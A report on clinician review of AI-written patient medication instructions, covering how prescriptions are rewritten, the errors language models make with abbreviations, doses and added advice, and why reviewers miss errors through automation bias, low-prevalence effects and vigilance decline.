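# Clinician Review of AI-Written Medication Instructions: Catching Errors and the Risk of Skimming

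## How a prescription becomes an instruction the patient can read

A medication direction is the part of a prescription that describes how to take the medicine. Prescribers often write it in a shorthand of Latin abbreviations and clipped English, which pharmacists read easily but most patients do not. Pharmacists and technicians have long rewritten this shorthand by hand in ordinary language for the label. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and produce new text in reply to an input, can now do this in seconds, though a clinician must usually approve the result.

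In this report, the source prescription is what the prescriber wrote, and the patient instruction is the plain-language text the patient reads. The reviewer is the prescriber, pharmacist or nurse who must approve, edit or reject the AI-written instruction.

### The parts of a direction

Take the source prescription "1 tab po bid prn pain". Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, divide a direction into five parts: a verb, a dose, a route, a frequency and auxiliary information, which covers such things as the reason for the medicine or a maximum dose. The example comes apart like this:

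| Part | Source prescription | Plain language |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | (none) | Take |
| Dose | 1 tab | 1 tablet |
| Route | po | by mouth |
| Frequency | bid | twice a day |
| Auxiliary information | prn pain | as needed for pain |

Put together, the patient instruction reads "Take 1 tablet by mouth twice a day as needed for pain."

Even this small rewrite involves some judgement. The prescriber wrote no verb, so the rewriter adds "take", which is right for an ordinary tablet but wrong for one the patient should chew. "Bid" alone means the patient should take the tablet twice a day, but adding "prn" makes twice a day the maximum. A more careful version might read "Take 1 tablet by mouth if you need it for pain, up to 2 times a day", where the rewriter has added "up to" based on their reading of what the prescriber meant.

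Not all directions have the same parts. Directions for a cream don't include a number of tablets, while "One tablet in the morning and two before bedtime" has two doses and two frequencies. Pais and colleagues call directions like the second example multi-line and consider them more error-prone, though they made up less than 2% of the directions in the Amazon Pharmacy data that the researchers analysed.

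A direction also makes sense only next to the drug it belongs to. With "500 mg before procedure", the patient has to work out how many tablets make 500 mg. Yang, Ward-Charlerie and colleagues (2018), in *Quality and Variability of Patient Directions in Electronic Prescriptions*, found a prescription for tablets of the antibiotic metronidazole with a direction to take 5 mL three times daily. The drug and the direction are each readable alone, so the mismatch shows only when they are read together.

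In a sample of 25,000 electronic prescriptions that US prescribers sent to one pharmacy chain on a single day in July 2014, the simplest direction, one tablet by mouth once daily, appeared in 832 different wordings. Just 25 distinct directions accounted for about half the prescriptions, while more than 3,200 directions appeared three times or fewer and together made up 16% of the volume. Many of these rare directions were complicated, such as an eye drop every 15 minutes for an hour, then hourly for the rest of the day, then four times daily. Anyone who rewrites directions, or builds software to do it, therefore has to handle many easy cases and a small but steady number of unusual ones.

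### From the prescriber to the label

In the United States, an electronic prescription leaves the prescriber's software, passes through a routing network and arrives in a work queue at the pharmacy. The direction usually travels as free text, although a coded format with a separate field for each part of the direction has existed since 2008. Prescribers still use free text because the coded format has two problems, which Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Work effort, readability and quality of pharmacy transcription of patient directions*: its list of terms is incomplete, and combining the coded parts can create new ambiguities.

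Pais and colleagues describe the next steps at Amazon Pharmacy, which are typical. A technician opens the prescription and retypes the direction in the pharmacy's standard style, a step called data entry. Prescriptions that arrive by paper, fax or telephone go through the same step. In pharmacist verification, a pharmacist then checks the typed direction together with the patient's details, the medicine and any interactions with the patient's other medicines. If the pharmacist finds a mistake, the prescription goes back for correction, sometimes after a call to the prescriber. Otherwise, it moves on to labelling, packing and delivery.

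A near miss is a mistake that somebody catches and corrects before it reaches the patient. Pais and colleagues give an example of why the second check exists. The source prescription for methotrexate reads "take 20 mg by mouth once weekly", but the typed version has "once daily", a one-word change that still leaves good English. Methotrexate is a high-alert medicine, meaning that a mistake with it is especially likely to cause serious harm. Taken every day at that dose, it can shut down the production of blood cells and kill the patient.

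Zheng and colleagues compared 529,990 electronic directions with the labels that a US mail-order pharmacy printed from them between January 2017 and October 2018. Staff had edited 83.8% of the directions, inserting or deleting a median of 18 characters. Using a standard model of typing speed, the researchers estimated that the editing took a median of 6.6 seconds per prescription, or about 11 hours a week for the whole pharmacy, not counting phone calls to prescribers. The edits made the directions easier to read, lowering the median level, by a standard readability formula, from one suited to 16-to-18-year-olds to one suited to children of nine or ten.

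The 83.8% figure counts any direction in which staff changed at least one character, and many of the changes were to house style, such as "by oral route" becoming "by mouth". It also comes from only one pharmacy. An earlier study that Zheng and colleagues cite found that community pharmacists in England edited 21.9% of electronic prescriptions. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the American figure may be higher because US prescribers use many different ordering systems and have no national prescription database.

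To assess quality, the researchers checked a random sample of 966 directions by hand. Before editing, 497 of them (51.4%) had at least one problem, such as a missing frequency or an abbreviation that patients would not know. Staff fully corrected 395 of these but introduced problems into 7 directions that had none, so 109 of the final labels (11.3%) had a problem. Yang and colleagues had found problems in only 10.1% of incoming directions, but they counted only faults likely to confuse pharmacy staff or require a call to the prescriber, so an ordinary abbreviation like "bid" would not count.

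The existing process is an imperfect baseline for judging AI, and staff introduce some of its faults. The 11.3% doesn't measure danger, because the checklist looked for missing parts, abbreviations and jargon, and would have passed the methotrexate label that said "once daily".

Zheng and colleagues recommend structured fields, but better forms may not make the rewriting unnecessary. In BMJ's *Electronic transmission of outpatient prescriptions still requires significant pharmacist oversight* (2020), Bryony Dean Franklin, a professor of medication safety, argues that some prescriptions will always need free text and that prescribers can also pick the wrong item from a menu. She therefore expects pharmacy staff to keep this role for the foreseeable future.

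### Where AI enters

Developers have put AI into this chain in two places.

In the pharmacy, AI drafts the direction that a technician would otherwise type. MEDIC, the system that Amazon Pharmacy built and tested, shows a suggested direction as soon as the technician opens a new prescription. The technician can adopt the suggestion, edit it or type something else, and the pharmacist verifies the result as before. Two people still handle the prescription before it reaches the patient, but the technician can now accept a finished direction without going through it part by part, as typing it would require.

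The AI drafts an instruction while the prescriber writes the prescription. Researchers in Brazil are developing such a tool for the country's national primary care record system, so far in simulation. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Supported Instructions for Medication Use*, Reis, Pagano and colleagues (2024) intended the AI's text for an optional free-text field called "Additional Recommendations", beside the menus where the prescriber selects the drug, dose and frequency. *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care* (Reis, Albergaria and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in which the prescriber can accept, edit or delete the draft and takes responsibility for the version the patient sees.

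The prescriber has one advantage over a pharmacist as a reviewer, because the prescriber knows what the prescription was supposed to mean. But AI-written instructions are harder to check than a pharmacy label, which restates the direction and adds little. The more detailed prompts in the 2024 study asked the model to explain what time of day to take the medicine, for how long, whether to take it with food or water, and what to measure it with. A source prescription like "1 tab po bid" contains none of this, so the prescriber has nothing on the page to check these details against.

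The AI also does not check the prescription for errors. *SOP for personalized directions in e-prescription*, the written procedure behind the Brazilian project, starts from a finished prescription and explicitly leaves errors of dose or route uncorrected, so a prescriber's wrong dose carries over into the patient's clear, friendly instructions.

A clinician can also produce instructions informally, by pasting a prescription into a general-purpose chatbot. Indigital's *Prescriptions to Patient Instructions*, an undated online guide for doctors in India, provides ready-made prompts. The doctor fills in the patient's age, education and mealtimes, adds a line such as "Tab Metformin 500mg BD with meals" (BD means twice a day) and gets back a timetable. The guide says the doctor must verify the output, and it recommends a "30-second safety check" of whether every medicine, dose and timing matches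 the prescription. But its sample prompts also request the colour and shape of each tablet, advice on missed doses and a separate schedule for fasting days. Checking against the prescription cannot confirm any of these, because the prescription does not mention them. One website is not evidence of how many clinicians work this way, but when they do, a busy clinician's review is the only check before the instructions reach the patient, since no pharmacy software is involved that could block a bad draft.

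### What a language model does with a prescription

An LLM learns from a very large body of text which words, or fragments of words, tend to follow others. It writes a reply one fragment at a time, choosing from those likely to come next given the request and the reply so far. This works very well for common shorthand, because the training text contains "po" and "by mouth" in matching places so often that the correct translation is also the likely one.

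An LLM can fill a gap in a prescription with a likely phrase. If the prescription names a tablet but gives no route, "by mouth" is by far the most probable completion. It is usually correct, but some tablets are for vaginal use. The finished sentence looks the same either way, and it doesn't show which words came from the prescription and which came from patterns in the training text. Abbreviations are a particular worry because many have more than one meaning, and *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* lists them among the things LLMs might misinterpret.

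A hallucination is content the AI adds that neither the source prescription nor a reliable reference supports. If the source is "1 tab po bid" and the draft reads "Take 1 tablet by mouth twice a day with food", then "with food" is a hallucination unless the medicine's official leaflet recommends it. If the definition considered only the prescription, the harmless "take" would count too. In their 2026 study, Reis and colleagues used the term more narrowly, for information that was unrelated to the prescription or made no sense, which would probably exclude "with food". Because definitions differ, hallucination rates from different studies are hard to compare.

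An omission is information the patient needs that is in the source but missing from the AI's text. If the AI drops "prn pain" from the first example, the patient reads "Take 1 tablet by mouth twice a day." Every remaining word is accurate, but a patient who follows the instruction will take a painkiller every morning and evening, whether or not they are in pain. A reviewer can find an omission only by checking the text against the source, because there is no wrong word to notice.

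### Two ways of not checking

The case for having a clinician review the instruction at the end of this process depends on the clinician actually comparing it with the prescription. That might not happen for two common reasons, which people often treat as one.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output instead of checking it oneself. It can occur the first time somebody uses a system. For example, a nurse who is unsure what an abbreviation means sees that the AI has rendered it as "every other day" and accepts that instead of looking it up. Complacency is checking a system less because it has usually been right, so it develops only after the system has a track record. For example, a pharmacist who has approved several hundred correct drafts in a row begins to check only that the patient instruction makes sense, and stops comparing it with the source prescription. When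 a methotrexate draft has "daily" where the prescription has "weekly", she approves it because the sentence is clear and complete, even though she may know every abbreviation in the prescription.

Most of the 62 Brazilian prescribers who rated AI-written instructions for the 2026 study raised concerns about overreliance on the technology, but the study did not test whether any of them missed errors when approving drafts.

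Pharmacy records also can't show how many errors still reach patients when a clinician approves every instruction, because the near misses they contain are errors that somebody caught. In a hypothetical example, 20 of every 1,000 AI-written instructions contain an error and the reviewer catches 15. The detection rate, the share of erroneous instructions that the reviewer catches, is then 75%. The log shows 15 near misses, and the other 5 erroneous instructions go out with a clinician's approval, looking just like the 980 correct ones. If the reviewer grows less careful and catches only 10, the log looks better because it shows fewer near misses, but 10 errors now reach patients instead of 5.

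## Mistakes AI makes when it rewrites a prescription

A reviewer can catch some errors by comparing the draft with the source prescription. Catching others requires knowing the medicine or what the prescriber meant by an abbreviation. The table gives an invented example of each main kind of error.

| Error | Source prescription | AI-written instruction | What the reviewer has to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
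| Wrong meaning for an abbreviation | 1 tab po tiw | Take 1 tablet by mouth three times a day | "Tiw" means three times a week |
| Wrong drug | MTX 10 mg po once weekly | Take 10 mg of mitoxantrone by mouth once a week | MTX here is methotrexate |
| Changed dose or frequency | 1 tab po every 12 hours | Take 1 tablet by mouth every 4 hours | The number is different |
| Wrong route or verb | 1 tab under the tongue for chest pain | Swallow 1 tablet for chest pain | The tablet has to dissolve under the tongue |
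| Added advice | 1 tab po daily | Take 1 tablet by mouth once a day with food | The prescription has nothing about food, and this medicine needs an empty stomach |
| Omission | 1 tab po bid for 7 days | Take 1 tablet by mouth twice a day | The 7-day limit is missing |

These kinds of mistakes overlap. Misreading "tiw" as three times a day also changes the frequency, but it can be harder to catch than the "every 4 hours" error. Anyone who compares "every 12 hours" with "every 4 hours" will see the mismatch. A reviewer who also thinks "tiw" means three times a day can compare the prescription and the draft carefully and still approve the draft.

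People make mistakes in the same parts of a direction as AI does. Pais and colleagues examined 795 near misses at Amazon Pharmacy and found that errors in auxiliary information were most common, followed by errors in dose and frequency.

### Abbreviations with more than one reading

Clinicians misread each other's abbreviations too. *Deciphering Abbreviations in Malaysian Clinical Notes Using Machine Learning* cites findings that 9 to 12% of physicians in Malaysia had made wrong diagnoses and given wrong treatments because they misread abbreviations. One of its examples is MR, which can stand for "mister", "mitral regurgitation" (a leaking heart valve) or "modified release" (a form of a medicine that releases the drug slowly).

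The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US non-profit organisation that collects reports of medication errors, publishes a long list of error-prone abbreviations and their known misreadings. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has a shorter "Do Not Use" list that includes QD and U. Six well-known cases fall into two groups:

| Abbreviation | Usual meaning | Misreading | Cause |
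|---|---|---|---|
| QD | once a day | QID, four times a day | Similar shape |
| U | units | a zero, so 4U becomes 40 | Similar shape |
| HS | at bedtime | half-strength | Two meanings |
| OD | right eye | once a day | Two meanings |
| OS | left eye | by mouth, from the Latin "per os" | Two meanings |
| MTX | methotrexate | mitoxantrone, a cancer drug | Two drug names |

The first two are mainly handwriting problems. A typed prescription reaches an LLM as characters, so a stray pen stroke can't turn QD into QID. The risk returns when software converts a fax or scanned page into text, or when the prescriber types the wrong letters. The AI may then translate "QID" correctly and still tell the patient to take four times the intended amount.

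The other four are ambiguous even when the prescriber types them clearly, but the rest of the prescription usually shows which meaning is intended. MTX by mouth once a week has to be methotrexate, because mitoxantrone is given only by infusion. Prescribers in Britain and India often write OD for "once a day", which is the only meaning that makes sense for a tablet.

The abbreviation OD is harder to interpret for eye drops because it can mean "right eye" or "once a day". Suppose the prescription is "timolol 1 drop OD" (timolol lowers the pressure inside the eye). An American pharmacist would probably read it as one drop in the right eye, with the frequency missing, while a British or Indian pharmacist might read it as one drop once a day, with the eye missing. An LLM could combine both meanings and write "Put 1 drop in your right eye once a day". That draft looks complete and agrees with the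 prescription whichever way the reviewer reads OD, but if the prescriber meant both eyes, one eye goes untreated.

Sometimes a direction doesn't contain the information needed to settle its meaning. *Development and Validation of Human-AI Collaborative Workflow in SNOMED CT Mapping* describes a system for coding clinical notes that takes the hospital department into account. The system expands PCI to "percutaneous coronary intervention", a procedure to open a narrowed heart artery, when the note comes from cardiology, and may expand it differently for other departments. A tool that receives only the text of the direction lacks this context, and may not even have the name of the drug.

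An LLM can also expand an abbreviation into a term that makes no sense in context. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to give advice on patient notes in 16 Kenyan clinics between July and September 2024. One clinician wrote "FGC" for "fair general condition", and the assistant expanded it to "female genital circumcision". A clinician at that clinic would see the mistake at once, but someone unfamiliar with the local shorthand might not, because the wrong expansion is a real medical term with the same initials.

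### How accurately models expand abbreviations

*Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) tested how well models expand clinical shorthand. The test used 100 pieces of shorthand from the discharge notes of one hospital's intensive care patients, each with as little surrounding text as possible so that the context wouldn't give away the answer. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, got 64% right. Meta's larger Llama 3.3 70B got 83%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 96%.

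The same two Llama models scored 64% and 76% on a second test, made up of 59 acronyms that each have at least two medical meanings. The surrounding text sometimes contained the answer, so these scores probably overstate how well the models interpret acronyms. The researchers did not run Claude on this test, because it might have been in Claude's training data.

Their explanation for the errors is more useful to a reviewer than the scores. Across the models, accuracy was higher for abbreviations that more training documents used in their medical sense. "PRN" appears with that meaning in an estimated 91,284 documents in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. "AVSS", meaning "afebrile, vital signs stable", appears in only 12, although clinicians used it 10,766 times in the hospital notes. Every model except Claude got AVSS wrong. Across all 100 shorthand terms, Jia and colleagues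 found almost no relation between how often clinicians wrote a term and how often it appeared in Dolma.

An LLM may not have learned an abbreviation that a clinician has used for years. Common prescription shorthand such as "prn" should be fairly safe. The riskier terms are those that one hospital or specialty uses every day but that rarely appear online.

These percentages are not error rates for prescriptions, because the 100 terms came from discharge notes and were chosen to include rare ones, whereas most directions use a few very common abbreviations. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. In the Kenyan clinics, physicians reviewed 1,469 of the assistant's responses and found hallucinations in 50 (3.4%). In 14 of those, about 1% of all responses reviewed, the assistant misidentified a drug or expanded an acronym wrongly. This rate is per response, so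 it can't be compared with accuracy per abbreviation.

A tool with high average accuracy can also perform poorly on difficult cases. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026) reports on a different task, answering questions about patients' records for heart registries. Trained staff agreed with each other on 98% of the answers. The LLM's accuracy was 96% in the simplest category of question and 62% in the most complex. A prescription tool could easily show the same pattern. In the American prescriptions that Yang and colleagues sampled, 25 distinct directions made up about half the total, so a tool could score very well overall while getting many of the unusual directions wrong.

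### Wrong drugs, doses and routes

*Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, a study of Chinese-language answers about inflammatory bowel disease, reports that ChatGPT mistook common drug names for the scientific names of mosquitoes and did not correct itself when the researchers questioned it further. Any reviewer who read that answer would reject it, but the wrong drug is much harder to spot when it is a real one that has a similar name to the prescribed drug or treats a similar condition.

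Pais and colleagues, who tested models from 2023, give the most detailed examples of wrong directions. A current model might avoid many of these errors, but they show what wrong directions look like in practice.

The most dangerous mistakes came from Anthropic's Claude 2.1, which the researchers gave ten pairs of original and corrected directions to imitate. One output added a dose of insulin at bedtime. Insulin lowers blood sugar, and too much can kill, particularly if the patient is already taking a long-acting insulin at that hour. Other outputs had the wrong dose or frequency, or left out a specific time of day meant to keep two interacting medicines apart.

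Pais and colleagues also wrote ten directions that resembled real ones and gave them to Claude, ChatGPT4 and Google's Gemini Pro. In one case all three models wrongly added "by mouth", and in another they used "take" where the medicine needed a different verb. For two directions, all three wrongly implied that the medicine was a tablet or capsule. For another, all three added the route "intramuscular" (injection into a muscle). The most worrying outputs contained a dose that the models had made up or misinterpreted.

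The setup partly explains these results. The standard prompt included the direction but not the drug, with an instruction to suggest the best version "with no more information available". Nobody could reliably choose between "take" and "apply" without knowing the drug, though a pharmacist would have asked what it was. Adding the drug's form, strength and preferred verb to the prompt improved the outputs, but at least one of the directions with an invented dose remained difficult.

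### Added advice and missing details

An addition is harder to judge than a changed dose, because some additions are necessary. Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, which tested AI-written summaries of specialists' recommendations for cancer patients at a German hospital. Existing methods for counting errors treated anything absent from the source as a hallucination, so a sentence explaining what a gene mutation is would count as an error even though a patient needs it.

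They therefore asked separately whether the text agrees with the source document and whether any background it adds is medically correct. They counted unnecessary or misleading material as a separate error, called noise. For patient instructions, answering the second question requires checking the medicine's leaflet.

Newer models still make mistakes with advice about food and timing. In March 2026, Huang, Sun and colleagues asked five chatbots 55 questions about HIV medicines for *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling* (2026). One was whether patients should take the HIV drug ainuovirine with food. Patients should take it on an empty stomach, because food raises the level of the drug in the blood and the risk of side effects. ChatGPT-5.2 answered that patients could take it with or without food, while the four Chinese chatbots (DeepSeek-3.2, Doubao-2.0,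 Kimi-2.5 and Qwen-3.5) answered correctly.

Another question was about a missed dose of Biktarvy, a combination tablet. The reference answer was to take the missed dose within 18 hours or otherwise skip it. ChatGPT's answer was to take it as soon as possible, with no time limit. Comparing the answer with the prescription would not reveal this omission.

The chatbots were answering questions, so the study can't show how often they would add bad advice on their own when rewriting a prescription. The researchers also used the free versions and asked each question only once, in Chinese. But the more detailed prompts in the Brazilian project call for advice on food and timing, so errors on those topics are relevant to tools of that kind.

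Evidence on omissions comes mainly from summarisation, where they are more likely than in rewriting a prescription. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a study in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, summarised 100 emergency visits. Clinically relevant omissions appeared in 47% of the summaries and hallucinations in 42%, while only 10% contained inaccuracies. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* reports that the original notes averaged about 800 words and GPT-4's summaries about 235, a reduction that requires leaving some details out.

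A direction of six or seven words doesn't need shortening, so the 47% figure for omissions would be a poor estimate for patient instructions. But omissions still happen. Pais and colleagues trained one model on 1.5 million pairs of original and pharmacist-approved directions. In the published examples, it often left out the frequency, the route or the type of medicine, and in one case it wrote a direction unrelated to the prescription.

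### What Brazilian prescribers found

The 2026 study by Reis and colleagues is the closest test of the whole task. They sent 1,111 invitations to health professionals in Brazil's public system. 134 people agreed to take part, but 72 of them never completed an evaluation, leaving a panel of 62 physicians, nurses and dentists.

The panel worked in a simulation of the national record system. Each member read at least three of 16 invented patient cases and prescribed one medicine for each. One of three models then wrote the instructions, and the prescriber did not know which. The models were ChatGPT-4.0, Llama 3.1 8B, and the same Llama model with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant passages (here from official patient leaflets) and adds them to the model's input. Each model received 66 evaluations, for a total of 198.

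Prescribers scored the instructions on correctness, completeness, clarity, simplicity and usefulness, which the researchers combined into a mark out of 100. The median was 88.4 for ChatGPT, 79.9 for Llama with the leaflets and 66.5 for Llama alone. The prescribers also reported any errors, in four categories:

| Error reported | ChatGPT-4.0 | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B with leaflets |
|---|---|---|---|
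| Could lead to incorrect use of the medicine | 15 (22.7%) | 19 (28.8%) | probably 16 (24.2%) |
| Contradictory or vague | 4 (6.1%) | 23 (34.8%) | 11 (16.7%) |
| Factual error, non-medical | 1 (1.5%) | 10 (15.2%) | 5 (7.6%) |
| Unrelated to the prescription, or meaningless | 7 (10.6%) | 9 (13.6%) | 6 (9.1%) |

Two figures in the first row differ from the published ones. The paper reports 19 errors, or 22.8%, for both Llama versions, but 19 out of 66 is 28.8%. For Llama alone, the published confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data) fits 19 errors. For Llama with the leaflets, the interval and the significance test result both fit 16 errors, so the published 19 in that column is probably a copying mistake.

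On either count, prescribers thought that about a quarter of the instructions could lead a patient to use the medicine incorrectly, a high rate for a tool meant to help patients follow their treatment. The leaflets roughly halved the number of contradictory or vague instructions but made no clear difference to the number that could lead to incorrect use. With only 66 evaluations per model, the study could have missed a modest improvement.

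The prescribers also disagreed widely. For each combination of case and model, the researchers calculated how much the marks varied as a percentage of the average mark. This was 4.2% among three dentists who rated one of Llama's dental cases, and 85.8% among six physicians who rated a case that Llama had handled with the leaflets, where the marks covered most of the scale. Some of this variation may come from the instructions themselves. Prescribers made their own treatment choices, so two people who rated the same case may have seen different instructions.

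More importantly, nobody independently checked which instructions were wrong. The study counted an instruction as an error only when a prescriber objected to it, so it missed any errors prescribers overlooked and included any harmless advice they objected to. The true error rate could therefore be higher or lower than a quarter, and the study can't show what share of errors prescribers catch.

The results also provide little evidence about abbreviations, since prescribers chose the medicine from a list that gave its full name, form and strength. The models are now old, and Llama 3.1 8B is the small model that expanded only 64% of the hospital shorthand correctly, so its results in particular shouldn't be used to judge a current system.

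### Why a wrong instruction reads as smoothly as a right one

A technician who struggles to understand a prescription often shows it by leaving a gap, copying the abbreviation unchanged or writing a question mark. An LLM usually fills the gap with a likely phrase and produces a complete sentence. In the methotrexate prescription, a single word tells the patient to take the medicine weekly rather than daily.

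If the AI drops the word "weekly", the most likely replacement is "daily", because most tablets are taken daily and "once daily" is a natural ending for a direction that begins "take 20 mg by mouth". The incorrect instruction then looks more ordinary than the correct one would have.

Software that scores text by its wording can also miss errors. Pais and colleagues used two standard measures of how closely a draft matches an approved direction, and warn that a draft with "every 4 hours" in place of "every 12 hours" can score well because nearly all the other words match. The model they trained on 1.5 million pairs also produced a confidence score for each direction, but these scores were misleadingly high on the difficult prescriptions where the model performed badly.

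Pakull and colleagues found that AI summaries can become more like expert writing without becoming safer. When they added a specialist's own writing to the prompt as an example, the summaries became more like the specialist's on most automatic measures. But the number with at least one critical error, meaning one that could harm the patient, rose from 5 out of 25 to 10 out of 25. The difference was not statistically significant and involved only one model, so the example may not have caused it.

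The Brazilian results fit this. ChatGPT's instructions were vague or contradictory far less often than those of Llama alone (6.1% against 34.8%), and prescribers rated their language as simpler. The shares of instructions that could lead to incorrect use were much closer (22.7% against 28.8%), and that difference could easily be due to chance. A vague or contradictory instruction gives the reviewer a reason to go back to the prescription, and ChatGPT's wrong instructions would have given that reason less often.

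Newer chatbots show a similar gap between clarity and accuracy. In Huang and colleagues' study, pharmacists gave the five chatbots' HIV answers an average of 4.53 out of 5 for clarity and 3.95 for accuracy. ChatGPT had the widest gap, with 3.91 for clarity and 2.78 for accuracy. Only Kimi scored higher for accuracy than for clarity.

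## Why reviewers stop reading carefully

Reviewers can miss an error even in the first draft they read, because of the way people read. They can also get worse at catching errors over a long shift or several months, as one correct draft follows another. Psychologists have studied both problems for decades, but mostly with laboratory tasks very unlike approving a patient instruction, so some of their results apply here much better than others.

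### Reading past a wrong word

Most people who hear the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" answer "two", even if they know that the Ark was Noah's. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) describes how Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this "Moses illusion" in 1981. Participants had the relevant knowledge and knew that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer, but they still gave the tempting wrong answer to 52.3% of the distorted questions. The rate fell to 26.5% when Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements that began with the wrong name and asked whether they were true.

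The wrong name has to be plausible. People missed it more often when it was closer in meaning to the right one, and nobody missed it when Nixon replaced Noah in a question about the Ark. Later studies found that similar-sounding names also strengthen the illusion. One explanation is partial matching, in which people compare only some of a sentence with what they remember and accept it if enough of it matches.

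An incorrect patient instruction can look almost entirely right. In "take 20 mg of methotrexate by mouth once daily", the drug, dose and route are correct, and the one wrong word, "daily", is closely related to the correct one, "weekly". Writing "mitoxantrone" instead of "methotrexate" is a similar error, because both are cancer drugs and their names sound alike.

Trying harder doesn't seem to help much. Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 people a multiple-choice version in which "can't say" was always one of the options, and they still chose the tempting answer for 49% of the distorted questions. Some may not have known the facts, which the researchers did not check in this first experiment. In later experiments participants could win or lose money on their answers, and the illusion shrank only slightly.

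Expertise reduces the illusion, which should help pharmacists. Print that is hard to read reduces it too, but the abstract of *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* reports that it also lowered the share of correct answers to ordinary questions, so making drafts hard to read would have a drawback.

Of all the laboratory tasks, the Moses question is the most like a patient instruction, because it is a short sentence with one wrong word. The main difference is that people answering it must rely on memory, while a reviewer has the source prescription beside the draft. If she compares "weekly" with "daily" directly, she doesn't need to remember anything. The illusion is mostly a danger to a reviewer who reads only the draft and judges whether it sounds right.

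### Seeing the AI's interpretation first

Comparing the AI's draft with the prescription works less well when the prescription is ambiguous. A reviewer who reads the eye-drop prescription first, "timolol 1 drop OD", has to decide what OD means and may notice that something is missing. If she reads the AI's draft first, she already expects OD to mean "right eye" when she gets to the prescription. The abbreviation then doesn't look ambiguous to her, even though she has read both texts in full.

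*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues more generally that when a recommendation is fluent and coherent, particularly one from an LLM, clinicians put less effort into thinking of alternative interpretations and are more likely to accept it uncritically. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes confirmation bias, a related habit in which clinicians give too much weight to evidence for the diagnosis they already have in mind and ignore evidence against it.

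Both are arguments about clinical decisions in general, and neither measures how reviewers handle prescription shorthand. A fairly simple experiment could. Half the reviewers would see the prescription first and half would see the draft first, with the same ambiguous abbreviations in both groups. If the argument is right, reviewers who saw the draft first should query fewer of the abbreviations.

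### Errors that hardly ever turn up

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked whether people become worse at finding things that rarely appear. Participants looked for a tool in a cluttered display of overlapping photographs. When half the displays contained a tool, people missed 7% of them. When only 1% did, they missed 30% and were quicker to decide that a display had no tool.

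In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many of these people had seen the tool but pressed the wrong key out of habit. They gave 20 young adults a similar task and let half of them press another key to reverse their previous answer.

| Displays with a tool | Tools missed, no corrections allowed | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
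| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before making corrections, the people in the right-hand column had missed about as many tools as the others. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity mainly makes people respond too fast, and that it has no effect on misses when people can correct themselves. But each group had only ten people, so the rise from 4% to 10% could be a real effect that the experiment was too small to confirm.

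More recent work points to other causes. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays, and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* cites findings that people miss rare targets even when they look straight at them. The usual explanation for these misses is that people come to demand stronger evidence before they call something a target, so they catch only the most obvious or typical ones.

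These explanations call for different remedies. An undo option would be enough for a reviewer who clicks "approve" and realises a moment later that the dose was wrong, but it wouldn't help a reviewer whose mind had wandered, because she wouldn't have noticed the error.

Whatever the cause, the effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists several remedies that Wolfe and colleagues later tried, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also led people to report more targets that weren't there.

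Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the low-prevalence effect would matter in radiology, where readers typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while participants in their experiment spent an average of less than 3 seconds on each display. However, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites later studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport security staff. A one-line instruction takes only a few seconds to read, so a pharmacist reviewing a queue of them works closer to the experiment's pace than a radiologist does.

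The comparison is also weaker because Wolfe's participants knew they were looking for a tool, whereas a reviewer has to look for any wrong drug, dose, route or frequency, and for anything missing. Even if errors as a whole are fairly common, each kind may be extremely rare. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, examined how rarity affects detection, using data from millions of searches by players of an airport security game with 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

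If 2% of drafts contain an error and one error in 20 is a wrong drug (both figures are invented), then one draft in 1,000 contains a wrong drug. That is rare enough to group with the items that players usually missed.

Reviewers are more likely to stop reading carefully as the tool improves, because they find errors less often. This problem doesn't apply to a tool that is often wrong. In the Brazilian simulation, prescribers judged that about a quarter of the instructions could lead to incorrect use, and at that rate a reviewer would see an error every few drafts.

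### Attention over a long session

Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, studied how long people can keep watching for something that rarely happens. His participants watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular jumps and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. This happened about 12 times per half-hour, according to Gizmodo. Mackworth published the results in 1948, and psychologists now call the decline in performance he found the vigilance decrement.

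People began to miss more double jumps after about half an hour. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging people to pay closer attention had no effect. In a later experiment they describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes also greatly reduced the decline.

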